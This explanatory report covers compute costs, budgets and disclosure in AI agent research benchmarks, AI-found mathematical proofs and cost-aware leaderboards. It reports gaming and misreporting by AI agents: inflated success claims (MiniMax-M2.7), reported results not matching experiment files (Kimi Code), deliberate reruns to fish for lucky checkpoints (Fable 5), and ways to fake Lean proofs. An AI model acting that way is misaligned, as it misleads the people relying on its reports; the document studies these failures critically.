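Shadow evaluations are slow because experts need days for each review. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) allows many more runs by using a narrower task, in which agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025.

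For each paper, the team chose the experiment that needs the least compute to support the central claim. One paper, for example, claims that a method improves image classification without the usual training calculations. The agent has to run its own experiment and match the reported accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. For each paper, the agent gets up to 96 hours of GPU time on an H100, based on an estimate of what the experiment needs.

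The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released:

| Tier | Released by the authors | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code | 33 | 12% | 15% |

Muse Spark 1.2 had the best result in the last tier. Across all three tiers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 papers, MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 10, and Muse Spark 1.2 and Qwen3.6-27B reproduced 36 between them. Each agent tried each paper at most once, so small differences mean little. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the results may not apply to those models.

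A language model graded each run from its logs and output files, ignoring the agent's own verdict unless the evidence supported it. It agreed fairly well with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82 for identifying successful reproductions (1 would be perfect agreement).

The agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available, or 18.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the most reproductions, used the largest share, 26.2%, and MiniMax-M2.7, which had the fewest, used the smallest, 10.4%. This doesn't show that using more compute caused success, since an agent that can't install the software has no experiment to run.

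### Six hours out of 96

Scores fell as the required compute rose, for all four agents. The published totals match grants of exactly 8, 32 and 96 hours for 59, 29 and 12 papers, which makes it possible to compare the most expensive papers with the rest:

| | 96-hour papers | All other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 48 | 352 |
| H100-hours granted | 4,608 | 5,600 |
| H100-hours used | about 286 | about 1,602 |
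| Share used | 6.2% | 29% |
| Average hours per attempt | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Papers reproduced | 1 (2%) | 72 (20%) |

The agents spent only slightly more time on the papers with the largest budgets than on the others. If the estimates are right, a paper in the 96-hour group needs more than 32 hours, so at an average of six hours, most attempts never ran the target experiment at full scale. But the estimates are uncertain, because the team could take only 20 of the 100 directly from the papers and had to work out the rest. The single success also came from a small sample of twelve papers, each tried by four agents.

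Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that papers that need more compute are also more complicated, since they more often require a full training run, while others need only a test of an existing model. The types of failure are consistent with this. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Another 68 attempts failed while installing software, never launched an experiment, or broke down before producing a number. More GPU time would not have fixed these problems directly, but an agent that overcame them might then have needed the full grant.

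Some agents probably stopped because they thought they had succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, listing 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Salunkhe and colleagues point to a similar pattern in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing its behavior. In MirrorCode, 97.4% of runs ended before using half their tokens, and agents tended to submit as soon as the visible tests passed.

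Unused compute could have helped with another group of 76 runs, in which the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Running the same experiment with several random seeds would show how much the result varies and whether the paper's figure lies within that range. An agent that kept rerunning the experiment until one result happened to match would only be exploiting random variation between seeds.

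### Four hours for every task

Time was a more common obstacle in *NatureBench* (2026). Its 90 tasks come from papers in Nature-family journals, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the published result on a hidden test. The strongest of the 12 agents tested, Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks and at least matched it on 47.8%.

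Every task has the same four-hour limit. The study attributes 24.4% of failures to insufficient budget or time, and 45.1% to the wrong choice of method. Salunkhe and colleagues contrast the first figure with their own benchmark, where the grants match the experiments. The contrast makes sense because a uniform limit is generous for some tasks and too tight for others.

The two benchmarks also reward different things. In RECLAIM, the agent is finished once it reaches a fixed number. In NatureBench, it can keep trying to improve the score, so almost any run could use more time. The 24.4% figure also rests on a judgment about why runs failed. Only repeating those runs with a longer limit would show how many would have succeeded, since some might have failed later for another reason.

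Older evidence suggests that four hours is short for open-ended work. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks in language model research, agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results. The same study lists impatience and poor resource management among the agents' weaknesses, so one benchmark can contain agents that need more time and agents that waste what they have.

### Faster hardware without better papers

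*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether compute is the bottleneck by changing the amount available. It used ResearchArena, a minimal scaffold in which an agent receives a computer science topic, chooses its own question, runs experiments and writes a paper. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, 117 in total.

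In the main runs, each agent had one RTX A6000 GPU. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the eight topics that need a GPU, this time using H100s, which are faster and have more memory. Codex's average review score was 4.51 out of 10 on the A6000 and 4.26 on the H100s. They conclude that compute is not the bottleneck.

This result makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for Codex. If each average covers 24 papers and individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85, as Codex's did with another reviewer, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25 points. A drop of 0.25 points is then compatible with no change or a small gain, but hardly with a gain of half a point. The upgrade is poorly documented, because the paper mentions one H100 in its setup and eight in its analysis.

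Codex reported its results honestly, but its experiments were typically too small, often using one dataset and one model. Faster hardware should make larger experiments easier, which makes it more striking that the reviewers did not rate the papers any higher.

Kimi Code spent an average of 4.1 hours on each paper, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. In 77% of its papers, the reported results did not match the files its experiments had produced. Zhang and colleagues connect these mismatches to its unused compute budget, since an agent that skips experiments has to get its numbers elsewhere. But time alone doesn't explain the differences, because Codex worked about half as long as Claude Code and had mismatches in 5% of its papers, compared with 31% for Claude Code.

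ResearchArena also shows why an agent shouldn't stop just because a lenient reviewer approves. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had misled the agents in the shadow evaluations, scored accepted papers at ICLR, another leading conference, only 0.25 points higher on average than rejected ones. Human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher.

### Compute spent on lucky reruns

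An agent can also spend a large budget without making progress. In InnovationEval, an evaluation by Epoch AI, an agent must invent a technique to improve a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the result with a method from a recent paper that the model had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $6,000 at the rate of $2 per GPU-hour used in RECLAIM.

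On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which allowed chance to raise their scores, and the transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

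The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, some of it on measurements that could only give misleading results. Even Fable 5.1, a later model whose training data probably included the human paper, abandoned that paper's method after starting to implement it and getting several negative results. This resembles the haste of the Personas and TabPFN agents, although one model on one task can't establish a pattern.

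### What an unspent budget can establish

If an agent stops at 30% of its limit and would have acted the same way under a higher one, raising the limit would not change the result for the system as tested. This rules out the simplest explanation of the failure, that the evaluator cut the run off.

A finding that an agent left its budget unspent applies only to the resource measured. The TabPFN agent had plenty of money but almost no time, whereas Sol had plenty of time but little money. Averages can also hide runs that reached the limit. RECLAIM's agents used 18.5% of their compute overall, but a few attempts may still have exhausted their grants.

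An evaluator also can't tell from the unspent budget why an agent stopped. The agent may have misjudged its work, or its scaffold may have accepted the first claim that the work was complete. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed, the other 80 stop early, and an evaluator restarts those 80 until their budgets are gone. If only two more succeed, stopping early made little difference, and the agents lacked some other ability. If 30 more succeed, the stopping rule was the main obstacle. The evaluator could not have distinguished these cases from the original runs alone.

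The shadow evaluations contain evidence for both explanations. The agents could have started fresh subagents to try new approaches but rarely did, which points to poor judgment. However, a bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues think the resets made little difference, because the two papers failed in similar ways. Eleven of the twelve people surveyed beforehand said that if the agents failed to reach even a moderate standard, a better scaffold would or might fix the problem.

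Stopping early can also be sensible. A full 96-hour grant costs $192 at RECLAIM's rate, so a buyer who values a reproduction at $500 would want the agent to use it all only if that raised the chance of success by at least 38 percentage points. This reasoning doesn't apply to the shadow evaluations, where the researchers had encouraged the agents to spend what was left.

To separate the effect of a model's judgment from that of its scaffold, an evaluator would need to run the same model on the same tasks with and without automatic restarts. The evaluator would also need to check the extra results for false gains like those Fable 5 found when its scaffold told it to continue in the image-classification speedrun. Some evaluators already restart agents by hand. Kirgis and colleagues point out that on PostTrainBench, a benchmark for improving small language models, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to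 continue each time it stopped before the deadline. If other models on the leaderboard did not get the same prompts, part of the difference in scores comes from the manual prompting.

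## Mathematical and cryptographic discoveries with exact checking

Mathematics and cryptography often give an agent a reliable way to tell when its work is good enough, which an agent writing a research paper lacks. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and anyone can test a practical attack on an encryption scheme by running it. Repeated sampling is also easier to defend here than in most research, because a correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. An exact check identifies any successful attempt, so pass@k describes what a user will receive.

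The failed attempts still cost money, and laboratories have often said little about them.

### The price of a result

Suppose a laboratory runs a system on 1,000 open problems at $300 each and solves 2% of them. It spends $300,000 and gets 20 proofs, at a cost of $15,000 per proof. An announcement could truthfully say that each successful run cost $300, but that would understate the cost of a result fiftyfold. The $15,000 figure is cost-of-pass applied to a whole collection of problems.

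Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, which raises the cost of each result further. If each failure costs $900, each result costs $44,400.

Neither figure predicts the cost of the next result, because that cost depends, as pass@k does, on how the success rate varies across problems. Rerunning the system on the 20 solved problems would help show this variation. If every problem has a 2% chance of being solved, the system will probably solve none of the 20 again, but if those 20 are the easy ones, it will solve nearly all of them.

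### Repeating the unit distance disproof

OpenAI made this kind of measurement for its best-known result of spring 2026, which concerns the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a shorter, human-verified version of the argument in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

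The model found the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. After the proof passed its checks, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the same problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the compute a model uses to work on an answer. OpenAI published the success rates as a curve, which METR cites as an example of a score curve that uses probability of success as the score.

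Such a curve helps show how much a discovery depended on luck. A laboratory that tries 100 problems, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of solving at least one. Readers could not tell from the resulting proof whether the model finds it every time or only rarely, but they could find out by running the model on the same problem many more times.

The curve can also help a buyer decide how long each run should be. Many short runs make sense only when checking is cheap. Suppose a $100 run succeeds 10% of the time and a $1,000 run succeeds 50% of the time. A proof then costs $1,000 on average with short runs and $2,000 with long ones. If an expert charges $500 to check the output of each run, the average rises to $6,000 with short runs and $3,000 with long ones.

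OpenAI's curve covers one problem, chosen because a model had already solved it. The announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection or the number the model failed to solve. So while the curve is good evidence about the unit distance problem, it is very weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

### A search through 353 Erdős statements

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind reported how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved. It used agents that write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. The most elaborate agent was run on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean collection and proved or disproved nine, or 2.5%. Inference cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures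 from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), or 9%.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the reported costs are less than the full cost of discovery, because finding out which problems were tractable was itself expensive. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or $11,800 per solved statement. The true figure is probably higher, since the agent could continue for up to 3,000 episodes (separate working sessions) before giving up.

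The price also depends on what counts as a result. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Some of the others were variants or parts of a larger question. Dividing the same $106,000 by four gives about $26,500 per resolved problem.

### Simple loops and evolutionary search

For their main search, Tsoukalas and colleagues used an agent that borrows ideas from AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves code. The agent's subagents share a database of unfinished proofs. Because a proof either passes or fails, checking gives the evolutionary search little guidance, so a cheaper model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The subagents can also call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove competition problems in Lean.

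The basic agent has neither feature. Each of its subagents works alone, edits a draft, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. When an episode ends, the subagent leaves notes for the next episode.

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two agents on the nine solved statements. They gave the basic agent 100 attempts per statement and the elaborate agent ten, with ten subagents per attempt. The basic agent solved all nine. It was about twice as cost-efficient on most of them, but on two of the harder ones the elaborate agent cost between a fifth and half as much.

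The comparison favors the elaborate agent because it used only the nine statements that agent had already solved, which excluded any that only the basic agent could solve. The basic agent's success is therefore strong evidence that a simple loop can compete, as simple sampling did against code evolution at $20 per problem. The cost ratios are less certain because ten attempts give only a rough success rate and costs varied a lot between runs.

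The choice of model made a larger difference. Both agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs. When the researchers gave the basic agent smaller Gemini models instead, it solved none of the nine.

### The same 68 problems for every model

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom, fixes its list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

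In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in 68 attempts (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts could cost at most $20,400 in total, so each solved conjecture cost up to $10,200. These scores don't establish that Astra is better than the others, because a model with an average success rate of 4% would still solve none of the 68 about 6% of the time.

By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. Several of the conjectures were much closer to being solved than the first scores suggested, but this doesn't show that the $300 limit kept those scores low. OpenAI used a newer internal model, and the count of 17 includes solutions by anyone, after any number of attempts.

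Requiring a Lean proof may also have lowered scores. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it within the budget. If the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library, the model has to prove those too, which may use more of the budget than the new argument itself.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker establishes that a proof follows from the formal statement and the accepted axioms. However, Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an unfinished proof compile, and an agent could also add the desired result as an axiom or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. FrontierMath Erdős uses the checker Comparator, which rejects all of these and replays the proof through Lean's core from scratch. The evaluator then needs to trust only that core, Comparator and the sandbox in which Comparator runs.

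Strict checking matters because agents can produce convincing drafts that prove nothing. In the failed runs that Tsoukalas and colleagues inspected, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. Other drafts relied on nonexistent results, described as established in the literature.

The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep fluctuating as larger numbers are included, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the DeepMind agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density remains open. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but only a person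 could decide which one answered Erdős's question.

The same difficulty arose with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers helped by supplying a candidate counterexample, and the agent then settled the intended version.

Automatic translation into Lean adds to the risk. Gemini wrote the 492 OEIS statements, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence. People then reviewed the results, and the 44 that passed were counted as successes. The price of the model calls does not include the cost of reviewing each candidate.

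A checked proof also does not show how many attempts failed or how much computation they used. That information exists only in the records of the laboratory that ran the attempts.

### Sixty hours and $100,000 on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives more detail about the resources used for one success. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at API prices. One researcher worked with the model over a week and mostly gave advice on project management.

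A 40-hour week of the researcher's time would add $6,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun. At that rate, the $100,000 would pay for about 670 hours of human work, or roughly four months. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many hours the reviewers spent, so we can't tell whether the model cost less than people would have.

The HAWK attack was relatively easy to verify because it can run from start to finish. Anthropic's second main result, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 but requires far too much data to run. Two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that learning the field, checking the claim and preparing the paper took several hundred hours. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000,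 nearly half the cost of the model calls.

The $100,000 for HAWK is the cost of one successful project. Anthropic mentions smaller improvements against several other algorithms but doesn't say how many targets yielded nothing or what those attempts cost, so the average cost of a new attack is unknown.

### What OpenAI disclosed in August and October

The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom, who call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", summarize him as saying that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the compute and the extent of human guidance.

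OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, says that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each, but not how many problems the model tried. A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the number was about 500. If that is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. This calculation only illustrates how much the cost per solution depends on the number of problems tried.

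On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The next day, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the model's architecture or the procedure. He argued that without this information, nobody could tell whether the system's abilities would extend beyond mathematics.

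The complaint about the failure rate was out of date by October 10, when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Each result used on average about three hours of the compute behind ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each result cost about $1,100 to $10,800, including failures. OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372 problems, which raises the range to about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

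These figures are incomplete. The three-hour average covers only successful runs, and failed runs may have taken longer. One of the most important results in the release, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have required much more computation. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts.

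| Work | Problems tried | Solved | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | At most $300 per attempt |
| OpenAI, August | Not stated | 10 | About $2,000 for the ten |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 | About three hours of Pro compute per result |
| Anthropic, HAWK | Not stated | 1 | About $100,000 |

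Checking was also incomplete when Leech and colleagues wrote. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* responds to concerns about how the company publishes. The company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set up protocols for revising and citing the papers, and promised better citations and exposition in future. These steps should make the proofs easier to use, but they would not by themselves show how much compute the failed attempts used.

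OpenAI had been more open in February, when it took part in First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by outside mathematicians. It published its proof attempts and judged that at least five were probably correct. Because the organizers had chosen the problems, everyone knew how many there were. In the second round, the organizers also ran the AI systems themselves, so the companies no longer controlled what was reported.

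### A valuable proof from an unreliable system

The mathematical value of a proof does not depend on how often the system that found it succeeds. The unit distance disproof would have been just as important if OpenAI had tried 10,000 problems to get it. Readers who want to use the result therefore do not need to know the failure rate.

Leaving out the number of problems attempted is a serious omission for anyone trying to predict how the system will perform next. Ten announced proofs could come from 500 problems with a 2% success rate or from 5,000 problems with a 0.2% rate. A mathematician with a new problem of similar difficulty would have ten times the chance of getting a proof in the first case. A laboratory can also make a new model look stronger than an old one by trying more problems with it.

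A published rate applies only to problems like those on the list. The 9% in OpenAI's October release and the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős come from different collections of problems, so they don't show which system is more reliable. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts.

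Mathematicians who worked with the DeepMind agents said that failed proof attempts improved their understanding of a problem. Because Lean had checked the completed parts, they could concentrate on the gaps. A laboratory that counts only finished proofs will therefore overstate its cost per useful result, though nobody has yet estimated the monetary value of partial results.

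## Leaderboards that report cost

A laboratory announcing a discovery can choose which costs to disclose, whereas an evaluator who runs every system can publish the cost of each run, including the failed ones. Researchers at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to do this for AI agents. It implements the cost-controlled comparisons that *AI Agents That Matter* called for.

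### How HAL counts dollars

HAL can test any agent that provides a simple Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the software runs tasks on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours. It logs every language model call under its task, then multiplies the tokens by the model's prices to calculate the cost. The published results use prices from September 24, 2025, which the team can easily update.

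The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs used more than 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Costs differed greatly between benchmarks. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate websites, cost over $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole study. Even a leaderboard designed to report cost can lack results for the most expensive systems.

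Calculating cost from tokens works well when model calls are the main expense, but it would have missed most of the spending in METR's speedrun.

### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues compared high reasoning effort with low or no reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract reports higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, 21 or more of the 36 would show no improvement about one time in five. The result is good evidence that paying for more reasoning was not reliably worthwhile, but not that it reduced accuracy. The high setting for the Claude models was modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens.

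To show how much scaffolds matter, the team cites two results on Online Mind2Web. The SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. But the two results used different models as well as different scaffolds, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

Better evidence comes from 24 comparisons in which the same model used both a specialized scaffold and a general one. Half used CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and half used a small selection of software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The specialized scaffold was more accurate in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the general one was cheaper in 20.

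### Drawing a Pareto frontier

HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is both cheaper and at least as good, or better at the same cost. Here are four invented systems:

| System | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1 | 30% |
| Q | $3 | 36% |
| R | $5 | 60% |
| S | $8 | 55% |

P, Q and R are on the frontier, since each step up in price brings a higher score, but S is not, because R solves more tasks for less money.

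HAL applies a stricter rule that also excludes Q. A user could send a random half of the tasks to P and the other half to R, which would cost $3 per task on average and solve 45%, compared with Q's 36%. HAL therefore draws the frontier at the highest accuracy that such mixing can achieve for each cost. The frontier includes the point at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose to use no agent.

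On average, fewer than a third of the models were on HAL's frontier for a given benchmark. Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, with token prices less than a hundredth of Opus 4.1's, was on it for seven. This does not make Gemini 2.0 Flash a good choice for most users, because HAL's rule always places the system with the most accuracy per dollar on the frontier, even if it fails most tasks. All these models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but the method still applies.

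The chart uses averages, so it also doesn't show how cost varies between tasks. Suppose R spends $2 on each of 90 tasks and $32 on each of the other ten, and solves all ten of the expensive ones, while S spends $8 on every task. R's average is still $5. If a user stops every run at $10, R no longer solves the ten expensive tasks and its accuracy falls to 50%, while S still solves 55%. S is then the most accurate of the four, although the frontier excluded it.

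The chart also doesn't show which tasks each system solves. If S can solve 20 of the 40 tasks that R fails, a user with a perfect verifier can run R on every task and S only on R's failures. Together they solve 80% of the tasks for an average of $8.20. A system that looks like a waste of money by itself can therefore be worth using for second attempts.

Failures can also cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked a flight with the wrong credit card, which is scored the same as giving no answer.

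### Expensive runs on ASI-Bench

HAL's typical run costs a couple of dollars. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, report much larger sums for 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and gave each project in several versions with different amounts of guidance. Three of the combinations show how loosely cost and score are related:

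| Model and scaffold | Cost per run | Score with full instructions | Score when the agent chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "xhigh" effort, Codex | $684 | 62.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" effort, Codex | $1,550 | 71.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | $2,728 | 72.3 | 40.7 |

When agents had to choose the method, Sol at ultra effort had the highest score of all 18. It cost $866 more than Sol at xhigh effort and scored 10.7 points higher, a difference well beyond the variation between repeated runs. Opus 5 cost four times as much as Sol at xhigh effort and scored the same.

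With full instructions, however, Opus 5 matched Sol at ultra effort and scored almost ten points higher than Sol at xhigh effort. A buyer who can write detailed instructions would therefore judge Opus 5 less harshly, though its scores come from a single run.

The amount of guidance also affected how many tokens agents used. They averaged 4.35 million per task with full instructions, about 5.4 million when they chose the method themselves, and 6.91 million when the instructions only named a method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method restricts the agent but still leaves it to work out all the steps. Rewriting a benchmark's prompts can thus change its token use considerably.

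### What a dollar figure depends on

Reporting cost in dollars puts model calls, experiments and tool fees on one scale and shows what a buyer pays. But prices can change while the systems stay the same. OpenAI has cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% since its release. If the model behind S became 80% cheaper, S would cost $1.60 per task and would replace Q on the frontier.

Caching discounts can matter even more. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) estimates the cost of a long biology project at $7,703. The project's agents used 75.1 billion tokens through the API of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all but 1.41 billion were cache reads. At the peak rate for DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, those cache reads would cost about $3,200 with the caching discount and about $97,000 without it. With the discount, they would cost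 about $220 on the smaller V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours, when prices halve. The project used both models, so its bill depended on which one the agents called and when.

Some listed prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected historical token prices and found some models listed at zero, which they attribute mainly to promotional offers. They left these out because even a very weak model would be on the frontier if it were free. They also left out some price increases caused by cheap providers dropping an old model.

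Hardware that a laboratory owns has no list price. The biology project used 2,020 GPU-hours, which the study values at an assumed $2 each, or $4,040 of the total. Assuming $4 instead would have raised the total to more than $11,700. The estimate excludes time when GPUs were reserved but idle, as well as a warm-up phase on a shared cluster, for which there are no records.

### Tokens, processor time and energy

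Token counts don't change when prices do, so they are useful for comparing runs of the same model on different dates. They are less useful across models, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured usage in tokens, but for only one when they measured cost in dollars.

*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) weights input and output tokens by price. It counts each input token as 0.17 of an output token because GPT-5.4 mini, the model it tested, charges six times as much for output as for input. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same price ratio, so the 100-round run from the first section comes to about 872,000 "output-equivalent" tokens, or 129,000 if cached input is weighted by its own price. These totals stay the same if a provider cuts all its rates by the same percentage, as OpenAI did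 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Processor time makes experiments on the same hardware comparable. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) gave each agent 1,610 CPU-hours, about 7% of the estimated 22,873 needed to screen every candidate material. Comparing CPU-hours shows how much computation an agent could save over brute force, whatever the machines cost. But processor time has to be measured carefully, because in a trial phase the cluster's scheduler recorded less than half of the time used. An hour on an H100 also isn't equivalent to an hour on an older GPU, and users of an API can't see how much processor time their requests take.

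Energy use can be compared across different kinds of hardware and across owned and rented machines, but it is a poor substitute for money. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour draws up to about 700 watts, which comes to about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy figures for closed models would have to come from the providers, because customers cannot measure them.

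### Falling prices and rising bills

If prices keep falling quickly, today's costs may seem hardly worth recording. Gundlach and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell among models on the frontier.

| Benchmark | Price fell each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
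|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

If the price of the $1,550 run on ASI-Bench fell by a factor of five to ten in a year, the run would cost $155 to $310. But only SWE-bench Verified involves agents working on long tasks, and its estimate is based on 13 data points. The range of that estimate includes factors below 1, which would mean a price rise, so the data are compatible with no fall in price.

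The main reply to the objection comes from the same study, which found that the price of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as a fixed score became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score needs a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. The range of 3 to 18 is rough because few models set records in the period.

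The objection is therefore strongest for people who can wait and who want something models can already do. But research often needs the best model available now, and the rapid rise in OpenAI researchers' spending shows that bills can grow quickly despite price cuts.

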